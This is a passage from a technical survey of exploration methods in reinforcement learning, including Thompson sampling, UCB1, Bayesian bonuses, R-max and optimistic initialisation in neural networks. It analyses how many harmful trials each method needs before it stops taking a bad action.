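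Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, instead measured regret in the agent's actual world. They considered two actions and two candidate worlds, and let *p* be the prior probability of the true world. After *T* choices, the regret is at most of order √(*T*/*p*) if the prior is poor and √((1 − *p*)*T*) if it is good. Lowering *p* from 50% to 0.5% makes the first bound ten times as large. Both bounds assume that no single outcome shifts the odds between the worlds by more than a fixed factor.

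Liu and Li then constructed cases in which regret grows as fast as the bounds allow. Their case for √(*T*/*p*) has two actions and two possible worlds. The first action gives the same reward in both worlds, so trying it gives no evidence about which world is real. The second is better, but the prior makes it look worse, so Thompson sampling rarely tries it and is slow to correct the error.

An overrated bad action gives the other bound, √((1 − *p*)*T*), which approaches √*T* as *p* approaches zero instead of growing without limit. An optimistic agent keeps trying the overrated action, and each trial gives evidence against it. The earlier calculation with odds suggests that the number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. Too much optimism about a bad action therefore leads to less regret than too much pessimism about a good one. Liu and Li conclude that Thompson sampling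 may explore too little in general.

Regret is a poor measure of how often the agent takes the harmful action. In Liu and Li's optimistic case, the bad action is worse by 1/√(8(1 − *p*)*T*), a gap they made small enough to be hard for the agent to detect. Dividing their lower bound on regret by this gap shows that the agent takes the bad action at least 0.2(1 − *p*)*T* times on average. For 10,000 choices and a *p* of 1%, the lower bound on regret is only about seven points, but it corresponds to an average of at least 1,980 trials of the bad action. If each trial also caused some damage that the reward left out, seven points of regret would mean nearly 2,000 cases of damage.

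The same regret can come from far fewer but more serious events. A designer would have to shrink the cliff's 100-point range to fit a scale from 0 to 1. Seven units of regret would then mean about 117 trips along the slippery edge and 12 falls.

Regret is also an average over many runs, which can differ widely. Liu and Li's proof relies on the fact that the inverse of the posterior probability of the true world has a constant average across runs. If the prior probability is 1%, the inverse starts at 100, and its average stays at 100 after any number of choices. In most runs, the agent identifies the true world and the inverse falls towards 1. To keep the average at 100, the inverse must become extremely large in a few runs, where misleading outcomes have made the true world seem almost impossible. In the optimistic case, these are the runs in which a lucky start makes the agent even more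 confident in the harmful action.

### Small errors and short tasks

A Bayesian agent can recover from a poor prior if it has enough time and the prior gives the true world some probability. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* that many tasks end before the agent can recover. For example, a news site may get only a few chances to recommend an article before a new visitor leaves.

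They compared Thompson sampling under a wrong prior with Thompson sampling under the right one, in tasks of *H* choices. The expected difference in total reward is at most

2*H*² × *d* × *B*,

where *B* is the largest possible gap between the average payoffs of any two actions. The distance *d* between the priors is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Horizon length enters as a square because every choice carries some chance that the wrong prior leads to a different action, and a different action early on can affect all the choices after it. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, apart from a constant factor, no better bound is possible in the worst case.

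With a distance of 0.01 and payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 2 points in a task of ten choices. In a task of 100 choices, the bound is 200 points, which is more than the agent could earn. The bound is therefore useful only for tasks of fewer than 1/(2*d*) choices, or 50 in this example. It does not help with a large, confident overestimate, because the distance between the two priors is then close to its maximum of 1, as when the agent is sure that an action is worth about 5 but it is really worth −1.

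The result also covers the optimistic version of Thompson sampling that uses the most favourable of several draws. The general bound grows with the number of draws, so an agent with this kind of optimism can be more sensitive to errors in its prior.

An agent that starts each new task from the same prior repeats the same harmful trials. With a loss threshold of 40 points, it would lose 40 points in every task where the prior is equally wrong. Simchowitz and colleagues propose estimating the prior from the first several tasks and using the improved prior in later ones. The harm from exploration then occurs mainly in the early tasks.

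More recent work trains the prior on records of past tasks. Cai and colleagues use a model that predicts the next outcome of an action from its description and its results so far. The agent fills in the unseen outcomes by sampling from the model, then takes the action with the highest total. This is equivalent to Thompson sampling but needs no handwritten prior. If the model is correct and gives an action less than a 1/*T* chance of being the best, the agent takes that action less than once on average in *T* choices. A correct model can therefore rule out most harmful actions before the agent tries any of them in the new task.

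Cai and colleagues show that if the model is wrong, the agent's regret is at most what it would be if the model were right, plus a penalty for inaccurate predictions. Developers can estimate that penalty from past data before the agent acts. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to choices where the agent first sees information about the situation, such as a reader's interests.

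But prediction accuracy is an average over the actions in the records, so a model can score well and still overrate an unusual action that rarely appeared. The error measure penalises confident mistakes heavily, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The basic version of Zhang and colleagues' method also assumes that the records show the outcome of every action, including harmful ones, so someone must already have taken those harmful actions.

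### Bayesian agents with extra optimism

The Bayes-optimal planner needs no added optimism because it already values information correctly given its prior, but its choices are hard to compute. Even for the traveller's two routes, De Lara estimates that a full table of optimal decisions for a year of daily trips would cover 133,225 pairs of counts. The exact calculation is infeasible for larger problems, so several methods plan with the agent's average belief and add optimism as a substitute for the value of information.

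Kolter and Ng's *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* introduced the Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), which adds *β*/(1 + *N*) to the reward for an action. Here *β* sets the size of the bonus and *N* counts the observations of that action, including the imagined ones in the prior. Araya-López and colleagues objected that BEB wrongly applies its optimism to the reward. In the problems they studied, the agent knows the reward for reaching each state and is unsure only where its actions will lead.

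Their alternative, Bayesian Optimistic Local Transitions (BOLT), makes the agent optimistic about where its actions will lead. Before each decision, the agent combines its current belief about an action with *η* imagined observations in which the action led to whichever next state is best for its plan. It then plans as if the resulting belief were true. The agent keeps the imagined observations out of its actual belief and adds the same number again before the next decision.

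Both methods raise the loss at which an agent gives up a risky action. In a repeated choice against a safe action of known value, BEB adds almost exactly *β* points to the earlier threshold of *n*₀(*m*₀ − *v*). BOLT adds *η* times the difference between the best possible outcome and the safe payoff. On the cliff, each imagined dry trip adds four points, so an *η* of 150 adds 600. The agent then makes about 100 more trips along the slippery edge and falls ten more times.

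According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), BOLT is less sensitive to its setting because the laws of probability limit its optimism. No number of imagined observations can raise the chance of a good outcome above 100%, while BEB's bonus can make an action look better than anything possible in the task. This limit helps unlearning only so much, because the estimated value of the cliff edge can never rise above −13, the value of a dry trip, but doubling *η* still doubles the number of extra falls.

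Araya-López and colleagues proved that when *η* equals *H*, the number of steps the agent plans ahead, BOLT is close to the Bayes-optimal planner on all but a limited number of steps. The number of exceptions grows with *H*². They proved a similar result for BEB, but it requires a *β* of at least 2*H*², and the number of exceptions grows with *H*⁴. They add that the proofs are loose and that much smaller values of *η* and *β* should be optimistic enough in practice.

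The guarantee measures the agent's closeness to the planner on average across possible worlds, weighted by how likely the agent believes each one is. An agent with a strong, overoptimistic prior can therefore meet the guarantee while repeatedly taking a harmful action. The proof also treats an action as known once it has enough observations, including imagined ones, so a strong enough prior makes an action count as known before the agent has tried it.

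Other algorithms are guaranteed to behave near-optimally in the true world, whatever the agent believes. They tend to explore too much, according to *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016), and can earn little reward for a long time. Researchers have often tuned them to get better results in experiments, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

Araya-López and colleagues tested the effect of too much optimism on a chain of five states. One action moves the agent forward along the chain, and the other returns it to the start for a small reward of 0.2. Staying at the far end earns a reward of 1 per step. On 20% of steps, the agent slips and takes the other action. The table shows the average total reward over 500 runs of 1,000 steps, for three priors that differ in how much the agent knows about the slips.

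| Agent | Separate belief for every state and action | One slip chance per action | One slip chance for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief only | 230.2 | 354.9 | 366.1 |
| BEB, *β* = 1 | 343.0 | 362.5 | 365.9 |
| BEB, *β* = 150 | 165.2 | 297.5 | 366.5 |
| BOLT, *η* = 7 | 289.6 | 367.0 | 367.9 |
| BOLT, *η* = 150 | 278.7 | 358.3 | 366.6 |

With separate beliefs, a small bonus raised the reward by about half, but a large one lowered it below what the agent earned with no added optimism. BOLT's results were less extreme in both directions. The theory requires roughly BOLT's higher setting, but for BEB it would require a *β* of about 45,000. The chain contains no harmful action, so the scores measure only how much reward the agents missed while exploring.

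When the agent knew that all slips had the same probability, the amount of optimism made almost no difference. It then learned about every action from every step, so it could correct a wrong belief quickly. A shared belief would help on the slippery cliff too, since a fall from one square would lower the estimates for all ten squares along the edge.

Added optimism can also be unnecessary from the start. In a maze where the prior already contained most of the structure, the agent that acted on its average belief scored −0.590, compared with −0.445 for BOLT and −2.127 for BEB at their best settings.

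## Why optimism is used and how many bad trials it costs

An agent corrects an overestimate by trying the action, but it avoids an action it underestimates, so it never gets the evidence that would raise the estimate. Designers accept the harmful trials that come with optimism because the agent may never correct an underestimate.

*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid et al., 2020) gives an example with one state and two actions. The left action gives a reward of 0.1 and the right one gives 1. Both estimates start at 0 and the agent is greedy, so it chooses its first action at random. Either reward raises the chosen action's estimate above the other, so the agent repeats that action forever, and half of all runs never find the better action. Adding an exploration bonus to the reward makes this worse, because the agent receives the bonus only for the action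 it takes. The paper's algorithm instead adds the bonus to every action's estimate, including those of untried actions.

Over 1,000 choices, the agent that starts at 0 loses 900 points in half of the runs and nothing in the rest, an average of 450. If both estimates start at 2 and the step size is 0.1, the agent takes the left action eight times in every run and loses 7.2 points. If the left action also broke something each time, the optimistic agent would break eight things in every run, while the other agent would break 1,000 in half of its runs and none in the rest.

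### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The name refers to a cat that, after burning itself on a hot stove, won't jump even on a cold one (Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*). *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) uses the example of restaurants. People go back to the ones they liked, so if a good restaurant serves them a bad first meal, they rarely return and correct their impression.

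Denrell and March show that learning by repeating what worked creates a bias against new options and against risky ones, meaning those whose payoffs vary widely. The bias weakens if the learner adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory, but the learner is then also more likely to persist with options that really are poor. Step size involves the same trade-off. A small step size keeps a single unlucky outcome from putting the learner off a good action, but it also makes a bad action slower to unlearn.

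The bias appears even if the learner only samples an option less after bad results, rather than avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive and only one more if it is negative. The payoffs have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the learner's final estimate averages −0.141 and is negative in 58.7% of cases. Ten more samples shrink a first average of +1 to about 0.17 in expectation, while one more sample only raises a first average of −1 to about −0.67. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation and disappears as the number of samples increases.

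Even Bayesian learners with the right prior can end up too pessimistic about an action. Denrell proves that their final beliefs are correct on average. But if learners sample more after a good start, and the prior and payoffs follow bell curves, most end up with a belief below that average, while a minority end up further above it. De Lara's traveller, who gives up the grass for good after an unlucky series of bites, is an extreme case of the same effect.

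People can also be pessimistic about options they have never tried. In Guo and Yu's *Why so gloomy?* (2018), 107 students played 200 short fishing games, each with 15 choices among the same four holes. Before each set of 50 games, they saw a report on how common fish were in that set's lake. After each game, 32 of the students estimated the success rate of the holes they had never tried. Their estimates were significantly below the lake's true average in three of the four lakes. The estimates also did not differ significantly between lakes with an average of 67% and lakes with an average of 33%.

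The students had no bad experience of those holes, so the hot stove effect within a game can't explain the result. A low starting belief can explain it, since the students couldn't correct that belief for a hole they never fished. They still earned only slightly less than the best possible strategy would have. In Guo and Yu's simulations, a low starting belief raised long-run earnings for a learner that wrongly assumed the success rates kept changing and chose partly at random, as the students seemed to do. Pessimism may therefore compensate for other errors, though it would not help a learner without them.

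### Many learners with one record

Pooling the experience of many learners does not solve the problem if each learner only wants the best immediate result. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who arrive one at a time, see all earlier customers' results, and choose one of two products. This is a bandit problem, a repeated choice among actions whose average payoffs are unknown. If every customer picks the product with the higher average result so far, the group behaves exactly like one greedy agent.

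Suppose one product succeeds 90% of the time and the other 40%, and the record starts with one trial of each. There is a 4% chance that the better product fails its trial and the worse one succeeds. The better product's average then stays at 0 while the worse product's average always stays above 0, so nobody buys the better product again. Over a million customers, this results in about 500,000 fewer successes. Averaged over all possible outcomes of the first two trials, the loss is at least 20,000 successes.

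More initial trials make this particular accident very unlikely, but Banihashem and colleagues prove that a substantial chance of failure remains. They also allow customers to be biased, as long as each one's rating of a product stays within a confidence interval around its average score. Pessimistic customers fail about as often as unbiased ones, however pessimistic they are. For optimistic customers, the chance of failure falls exponentially as their optimism increases. But any fixed degree of optimism leaves some chance of failure, so the expected loss still grows in proportion to the number of customers. To prevent this, optimism has to increase with the logarithm of that number.

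Only a small share of customers need to be optimistic, because they will try the neglected product and the rest can learn from the results. The same arrangement may suit a fleet of robots that share a record, because a few of them could explore under closer supervision.

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, asked whether the failures would disappear if each customer made several choices, which would give them a reason to explore. They assumed that trying a product has a small cost and that each customer plans optimally for their own few choices. For any fixed number of choices per customer, the group still gets stuck on the worse product with positive probability, and its expected loss grows in proportion to the number of customers. Exploring only as much as is useful within a short task is therefore not enough to prevent these failures.

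### A bonus that brings the agent back

UCB1, an algorithm from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, corrects errors in both directions. It tries each action once and then always takes the action with the highest value of

average payoff + √(2 ln *t* / *N*),

where *t* and *N* again count all choices and the trials of that action, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average can stray from the truth. For any given number of trials, the chance that an action's true average lies above its score is at most 1/*t*⁴.

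If the better product fails its first trial and the worse one succeeds, a greedy agent stays with the worse product forever. UCB1 returns to the better one after at most five trials of the worse one, even if all five succeed. After five successes, the worse product's score is 1.85 (an average reward of 1 plus a bonus of 0.85), while the better product's bonus alone has risen to 1.89.

The same bonus also sends the agent back to actions that deserve their low estimates. UCB1 can take a worse action in a given round only if at least one of three conditions holds:

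- the best action has been so unlucky that its score is below its true average
- the worse action has been so lucky that its average exceeds the truth by more than its bonus
- the worse action's bonus is still more than half the gap between the two true averages.

Auer and colleagues show that luck accounts for at most about four trials of the worse action on average, however long the agent runs. The third condition no longer holds once the agent has tried that action 8 ln *T* / gap² times, where *T* is the total number of rounds and the gap is the difference between the two actions' success rates. For success rates of 0.9 and 0.4 over a million rounds, these two amounts add up to a limit of about 446 trials on average.

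The actual number of bad trials is usually lower, because the proof allows for bad luck that rarely happens. If both averages equal their true values, the two scores are level after about 108 trials. The constant of 8 also comes partly from using a simple algorithm. Auer and colleagues' more complicated UCB2 can bring it close to 1/2, but this adds a term that doesn't depend on the total number of trials and grows without limit as the constant approaches 1/2.

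### The smallest number of bad trials

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no algorithm can avoid this kind of cost altogether. Their bound applies to any uniformly good learner, meaning one whose trials of worse actions grow more slowly than any power of *T*, whatever the true success rates are. In the long run, such a learner must take a worse action at least

ln *T* / *D*

times on average. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly trials of the worse action would distinguish its true success rate from the best action's. For rates of 0.4 and 0.9 it is 0.75, which gives about 18 trials in a million rounds. *Bandit theory part I* (2016) notes that the result holds for other kinds of payoff as well as success or failure.

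The logarithm comes from the need to avoid giving up a good action by mistake. An action that has succeeded in 40% of its trials so far might have a true success rate above 90%. If the agent wrongly gives it up, it could lose reward in each of the million rounds, so the chance of that error has to be about one in a million. An action with a true success rate of 90% has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of doing as badly as 40% over 18 trials. In a longer run, the same mistake could lose more reward, so the agent needs more evidence.

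The table compares the limits for the two success rates. For short runs, the Lai–Robbins figures are only a guide, because the theorem describes what happens as *T* grows without limit.

| Rounds | UCB1, proven upper limit | UCB1, ignoring noise | Lai–Robbins lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 225 | 36 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 299 | 62 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 373 | 87 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 446 | 108 | 18 |

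Most of the bad trials happen early. In the noise-free calculation, a third of UCB1's 108 bad trials fall within the first 1,000 rounds, and by the end they are more than 100,000 rounds apart. The trials never stop on their own, but a designer can end them by switching off the bonus after a fixed number of rounds. Any action the agent underrates at that point will then stay underrated.

An agent that always takes the same action needs no bad trials if that action is the best, but it is not uniformly good because it would lose reward in every round if another action were better. The Lai–Robbins bound also assumes that the agent learns about an action only by taking it, so information from other sources can reduce the number of trials.

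Sharing results between agents also reduces the number of bad trials. If 1,000 robots each make a million choices and learn separately, the bound implies about 18,400 bad trials in total. If they could pool their results instantly, they would behave like a single learner making a billion choices, and the bound would be about 28.

UCB1 uses the most trials on actions that are only slightly worse than the best one. Reducing the gap from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the limit on these trials a hundredfold, to about 44,200 in a million rounds, and raises the largest possible loss from about 220 points to 2,200. By contrast, with a high starting value and a fixed step size, the worst actions caused the largest total loss, and under a Bayesian prior the loss threshold was the same for all actions.

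### Optimism in a learned model

UCB1 deals with repeated choices in one situation. R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) extends the principle to tasks in which actions lead to new states. Its model initially assumes that every action leads to an imaginary state that always gives the maximum reward. The agent records the real reward the first time it takes an action, but it keeps the imaginary destination until it has tried the action a set number of times. It then marks the action as known and predicts the next state from the frequencies it has observed.

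Whenever an R-max agent follows its plan, it either earns close to the best possible reward or has a good chance of learning about an action it doesn't yet know. Brafman and Tennenholtz use this fact to prove that R-max reaches a near-optimal average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the task. Their proof gave a formal reason for using optimism, which had been a rule of thumb among researchers for years.

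Suppose the agent plans ten steps ahead, the largest reward is 1, and a known safe action gives 0.8 at each step. A risky action gives no reward and leaves the agent where it is. After one trial, the agent has learned that the risky action gives no reward, but its model still predicts that the action leads to the largest reward on each of the nine remaining steps. The agent therefore values the risky action at 9 and the safe one at 8, so it keeps taking the risky action until it reaches the set number of trials. As with Even-Dar and Mansour's starting values, worse outcomes don't make the agent stop sooner.

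The proof requires at least (4*NHR*/*ε*)³ trials of each action in each state, where *N* is the number of states, *H* the number of steps the agent plans ahead, *R* the largest reward and *ε* the permitted error. For two states, ten steps, a largest reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, this comes to 512 million trials. In practice, users of R-max have to choose a far smaller number and give up the guarantee.

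Szita and Lőrincz's optimistic initial model includes the same imaginary paradise, the Garden of Eden, but the agent revises its model after every visit. It starts as if each action had already led to Eden once, so the predicted chance of reaching Eden is 50% after one real trial and 10% after nine. In a repeated choice, this is the same as a prior with a strength of one, so the number of harmful trials grows in proportion to the value of Eden.

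The guarantee again requires extreme optimism. In a task with one state, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed error of 0.6 (out of a possible total of 10), Eden's reward would have to be more than 400,000 times the largest real reward for the guarantee to hold with 95% probability. In their experiments, Szita and Lőrincz instead searched for a value that worked well.

One test, RiverSwim, has six positions along a river. Staying at the lower end gives a reward of 5 per step and reaching the upper end gives 10,000, but each attempt to swim upstream succeeds only 30% of the time. Eden's reward was set to just 2,000, less than the real reward of 10,000. In the other test, SixArms, the agent chooses among six slot machines with different rewards and chances of winning that range from 100% down to 1%. The table gives the average total reward over 5,000 steps, in millions.

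| Method | RiverSwim | SixArms |
|---|---|---|
| R-max | 3.01 | 2.82 |
| Count-based bonus (MBIE-EB) | 3.09 | 9.49 |
| Optimistic initial model | 3.20 | 10.01 |

R-max probably did so badly in SixArms because it ignores much of what it has learned about an action until it has tried that action enough times, while the other two methods use each result immediately.

A third test is more relevant to harm. It used a maze of 50 by 50 squares, and the agent lost 10 points on about a fifth of them. The optimistic initial model learned a nearly perfect policy in all 20 runs, after about 31,000 steps on average. An agent that moved at random 20% of the time never found the route to the main goal, and one that did so 40% of the time succeeded in four runs. Szita and Lőrincz counted steps rather than visits to the penalty squares, so the results don't show which method did the least damage while learning.

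These guarantees all hold only if the agent can keep returning to a state to compare its options, so they don't apply when exploration can destroy the agent.

### Optimism compared with random exploration

The simplest alternative to a bonus is to act at random some of the time. With two actions, an agent that does so in one round out of ten randomly picks the worse one about 50,000 times in a million rounds. Auer and colleagues show that the number of bad picks can grow logarithmically, as it does with UCB1, if the share of random choices shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. But the designer then needs to know in advance how small the gap between the best action and the next best might be.

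In their experiments, a well-tuned version of this method beat the others on most problems, but its results got worse quickly when the tuning was off. It also did poorly when the inferior actions varied widely in quality, because a random choice is as likely to pick a terrible action as a mediocre one. With UCB1, the limit on how often an inferior action is expected to be tried depends on how bad it is. The limit is about 64 times lower for an action that is 0.8 worse than the best than for one that is 0.1 worse.

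Thompson sampling uses randomness more selectively, choosing each action with the probability the agent assigns to it being the best, but its results depend on the prior. Osband and Van Roy (2017) argue in *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that it usually learns faster than optimistic methods in tasks with many steps. In their comparison on a version of RiverSwim, the Thompson sampling agent learned much faster than the optimistic one.

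One of their examples shows why. An agent can take a high road, which it knows pays 1 in total, or a low road with 100 uncertain steps and an expected total of 0. The uncertainties about the steps are independent, so they largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is only 0.5. Thompson sampling takes the low road when a random draw of that road's value exceeds 1, which happens 2.3% of the time.

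Typical optimistic methods add a separate bonus for each step, as if the agent could be lucky on all of them at once. With a bonus of one standard deviation per step, the total bonus is 5 instead of 0.5, so the agent takes the low road every time. If the expected total stays at 0, the agent continues until the total's standard deviation has dropped to 0.1, when the low road has practically no chance of being better. The same error occurs when an action can lead to many states. Osband and Van Roy add that an optimistic method could combine the uncertainties correctly and do at least as well as random sampling, but may be infeasible to compute.

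Faster learning generally means fewer harmful trials, but their timing also matters. UCB1's counts and averages determine its choices, so an engineer can work out when it will next try a risky action and arrange supervision. By contrast, a Thompson sampling agent could take the action in any round.

### What regret counts

All the guarantees above for bandit problems concern regret. To calculate it, multiply the number of times each worse action is tried by the gap between its average reward and the best action's, then add the results. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.4, each bad trial adds half a point. Regret is the same whether a failure means a dropped box or an injured worker, unless the designer has given the two outcomes different rewards. If the slippery cliff had no penalty for a fall, every trip along the safe route would add to regret.

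A higher penalty reduces falls, but less than one might expect, because UCB1 needs payoffs between 0 and 1 and the designer has to divide all rewards by the size of the largest loss. The table shows the limits for a million trips when the agent falls on one edge trip in ten.

| Penalty for a fall | Falls under UCB1, upper limit | Falls for any uniformly good learner, lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,070 | 41 |
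| 1,000 | 1,200 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 1,115 | 3 |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold cuts UCB1's limit by less than two-thirds. However large the penalty becomes, the rescaled gap between the routes can't exceed 0.1, the chance of a fall, so the limit never drops below about 1,100 falls. The Lai–Robbins figure keeps shrinking, because a higher penalty lowers the fall rate at which the edge would be worth taking. The agent still has to fall to learn that the true rate is higher, but a few falls are enough.

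## Optimism and forgetting in neural networks

A neural network's value estimates share weights, so updating one estimate can change others. As a result, an untried action can lose its high starting value before the agent tries it, and an abandoned action can regain a high value.

A simple model illustrates how learning about some actions can erase optimism about untried ones. Each estimate is the sum of two numbers, one shared by all actions in all states and one specific to that action in that state. The shared number starts at 5 and the specific ones at 0, and each update splits its correction equally between the two. Once the agent has learned that one action gives a reward of 1, the shared number has dropped to 3, and so has the estimate for every untried action. After nine such actions, the estimates for untried actions have dropped to 1.4, and after 39 to 1.1. If a greedy agent then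 finds an action that gives a reward of 2 in some state, it will never try the remaining actions there, even if one of them gives 3. If the estimates were stored separately in a table, those for the remaining actions would still be 5, and the agent would try them. Sharing can also reduce harm, for instance when a fall from one square lowers the estimates for the whole cliff edge.

Real networks are harder to predict than this model. Rashid and colleagues set the final layer of ten small networks so that their outputs started at about 3, then trained all ten on the same data points. Away from those points, the networks' outputs differed widely. A designer therefore can't know which untried actions will still have high estimates after some training. Standard networks also start with estimates near zero, which is the lowest possible value if rewards are never negative.

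### Shifting the rewards

If a network's estimates start near zero, a designer can make zero optimistic by lowering the rewards. Machado and colleagues did this for agents that estimate values as a weighted sum of features, which is a simpler way to share what is learned across situations than a neural network. Their Atari agents used 28,672 features, each recording whether a certain colour appeared in a certain part of the screen. Starting every estimate at the same high value is awkward with these features because the number of active features varies from screen to screen.

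Their method first divides all rewards by the size of the first nonzero reward the agent receives. It then subtracts 1 − *γ* from the reward at every step, where *γ* is the discount factor. With a *γ* of 0.99, the agent loses 0.01 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 1 over infinitely many steps. This lowers all true values by 1, so an estimate of 0 now has the same effect as an estimate of 1 did before.

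The subtraction affects safety because an agent that loses a little reward on every step can stop the losses by ending the episode, including through a fatal accident. Machado and colleagues therefore penalize the agent at the end of an episode for all the steps it has skipped. With a *γ* of 0.99, an agent that finishes 100 steps early loses about 0.64.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to neural networks in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. They show that adding a constant *b* to every reward is equivalent to lowering all starting values by *b*/(1 − *γ*). At a *γ* of 0.99, subtracting 0.1 from each reward has the same effect as raising every starting value by 10. Adding a positive constant makes the agent cautious, which they recommend for training on a fixed set of records, where the agent can't correct an overestimate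 by trying the action.

In their example, an agent has to cross a grid to a goal in the opposite corner and gets no reward until it arrives. Subtracting a constant from the reward made Q-learning find the goal much sooner, and it also worked better than a bonus based on visit counts. But reward subtraction had failed with a deep network two years earlier, when Rashid and colleagues subtracted 0.1, 1 or 10 in a task with a small reward nearby and a large one far away. The agent took the small reward every time.

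The two results are compatible because the equivalence concerns only the initial estimates. How long the optimism lasts depends on how the network generalises, which the formula doesn't cover.

### Keeping the optimism outside the network

Rashid and colleagues' solution is to leave the network's starting values alone and store the optimism separately. Their algorithm, Optimistic Pessimistically Initialised Q-Learning (OPIQ), replaces each estimate *Q* with

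*Q* + *C* / (*N* + 1)^*M*,

where *N* counts how often the agent has tried the action in that state. An untried action gets the full bonus *C*, whatever the network has learned elsewhere. The exponent *M* sets how fast the bonus shrinks. If *M* is 2, one trial reduces it to a quarter of *C* and nine trials reduce it to a hundredth.

The agent uses the increased values when it chooses an action, which leads it to try actions it has never taken in that state. It also uses them to value the next state when it updates an estimate, so a state with untried actions looks valuable and the agent has a reason to return there. This also slows the unlearning of any harmful action that leads to such a state, as high starting values do when values are stored in a table.

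OPIQ also needs an ordinary exploration bonus on the reward, because the count term only shrinks and a few unlucky trials could otherwise make the agent abandon a good action permanently. With both bonuses and an *M* of at least 1, the tabular version of OPIQ has a regret bound of the same order as that of Jin and colleagues' algorithm.

The settings greatly affect the number of harmful trials. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 1 and the risky one −1, the network estimates both correctly from the start, and the agent has tried the safe action so often that its bonus is negligible. With a *C* of 100, the count term alone makes the agent take the risky action seven times if *M* is 2 and 2,499 times if *M* is 0.5.

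An agent that needs seven harmful trials to unlearn a risky action needs seven in each situation it counts separately. In tasks with images, exact counts are useless because the same picture rarely appears twice, so Rashid and colleagues convert each image into a short code and count the codes. Coarse codes leave too little optimism for places that are really new, while fine codes add optimism where the network could have generalised from earlier experience. If the codes divide one stretch of cliff into 50 situations, the agent needs 350 harmful trials there instead of seven.

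They tested OPIQ in three environments where rewards are rare:

- **A chain of 100 states.** The agent starts near the left end and has 109 steps. Moving left at the left end pays 0.001, and moving right at the right end pays 1.
- **A maze shown as an image.** The agent has 250 steps to find a goal worth 10 points, and nothing else gives a reward.
- **Montezuma's Revenge.** In this Atari game, a player has to explore many rooms and rewards are far apart.

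On the chain, OPIQ clearly beat a deep Q-network (DQN, the standard combination of Q-learning and a neural network) that had only a count-based reward bonus. Raising the output of the DQN's final layer by 1 at the start also helped a lot. In the maze, the same change had very little effect, and OPIQ was the only method in the main comparison that found the goal. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms, significantly more than the other methods, in 12.5 million steps, a quarter of the usual training time.

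The researchers also removed parts of OPIQ to see which mattered. Without optimism about later states, the agent still found the goal in the maze, but its rewards were less stable. Consistent with this, the best settings for the maze had a *C* of 100 for choosing actions and only 0.01 for valuing the next state. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from trying new actions. The experiments were small, with 20 runs on the chain, eight in the maze and four in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers reported each method at its best settings, and they measured rewards and exploration rather than harm.

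Newer methods also keep optimism separate from the main estimates, though they often use additional networks. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each agent a second network with optimistic estimates, which the agent uses only when it explores. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* trains another network to match each of several fixed random networks. An action's bonus is the largest remaining error, which tends to be high for actions unlike those the agent has tried.

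A bonus computed by a network can also vanish through generalisation. Rashid and colleagues saw this in the maze with an earlier method, DORA, whose bonuses quickly dropped to zero. A table of counts avoids the problem, but the designer must decide which situations to treat as the same.

### Lookup tables for 2048

Guei and colleagues used lookup tables that each cover patterns of tiles on six squares, because the game 2048 has far too many boards for a table with one entry per board. They divided the starting value evenly among the tables. An update changes the estimate for every board that contains one of the updated patterns, but entries for patterns the agent has never seen keep their full starting value. Optimism therefore lasts longer than it would in a deep network.

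How long the optimism lasts still depends on the step size. In the experiments described earlier, the smaller agent gained almost nothing from optimistic starting values unless each entry had its own step size, which shrank when successive corrections had opposite signs. With these step sizes, the agent averaged about 280,000 points from a starting value of 320,000, compared with 265,000 from a starting value of zero. It built the 32,768 tile in 5% of games with the optimistic start and in none with the zero start.

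For the larger agent, shrinking step sizes worked best near the end of training. Using them for the last 10% of training gave an average of 371,000 points, while using them for the last 90% gave 299,000, less than an agent without any optimism. The researchers think the steps became too small before the agent had explored enough.

The best program in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (Guei, 2023) averaged 625,377 points and built the 32,768 tile in 72% of 100 test games. Guei called this the highest performance of any learning-based program for the game. Optimism explains only part of the result, because the program also searched several moves ahead. With the shallowest search, it averaged 413,000 points. The previous record of 609,104 is within the margin of error of the new score, but the older program needed five times as many stored numbers.

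In the game 2048, optimistic starting values solved an exploration problem that other methods, including random moves, had failed to solve, though losing a game does no damage.

### Optimistic labels for recorded data

An agent may start a new task with records of what happened earlier in its environment, for instance from people or another agent. The records show where actions lead but not what rewards they earn in the new task. *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fills in the missing rewards optimistically. It labels each recorded step with the reward predicted from the agent's own experience, plus a bonus for being unlike anything the agent has visited. The agent then trains on its own experience and the labelled records together.

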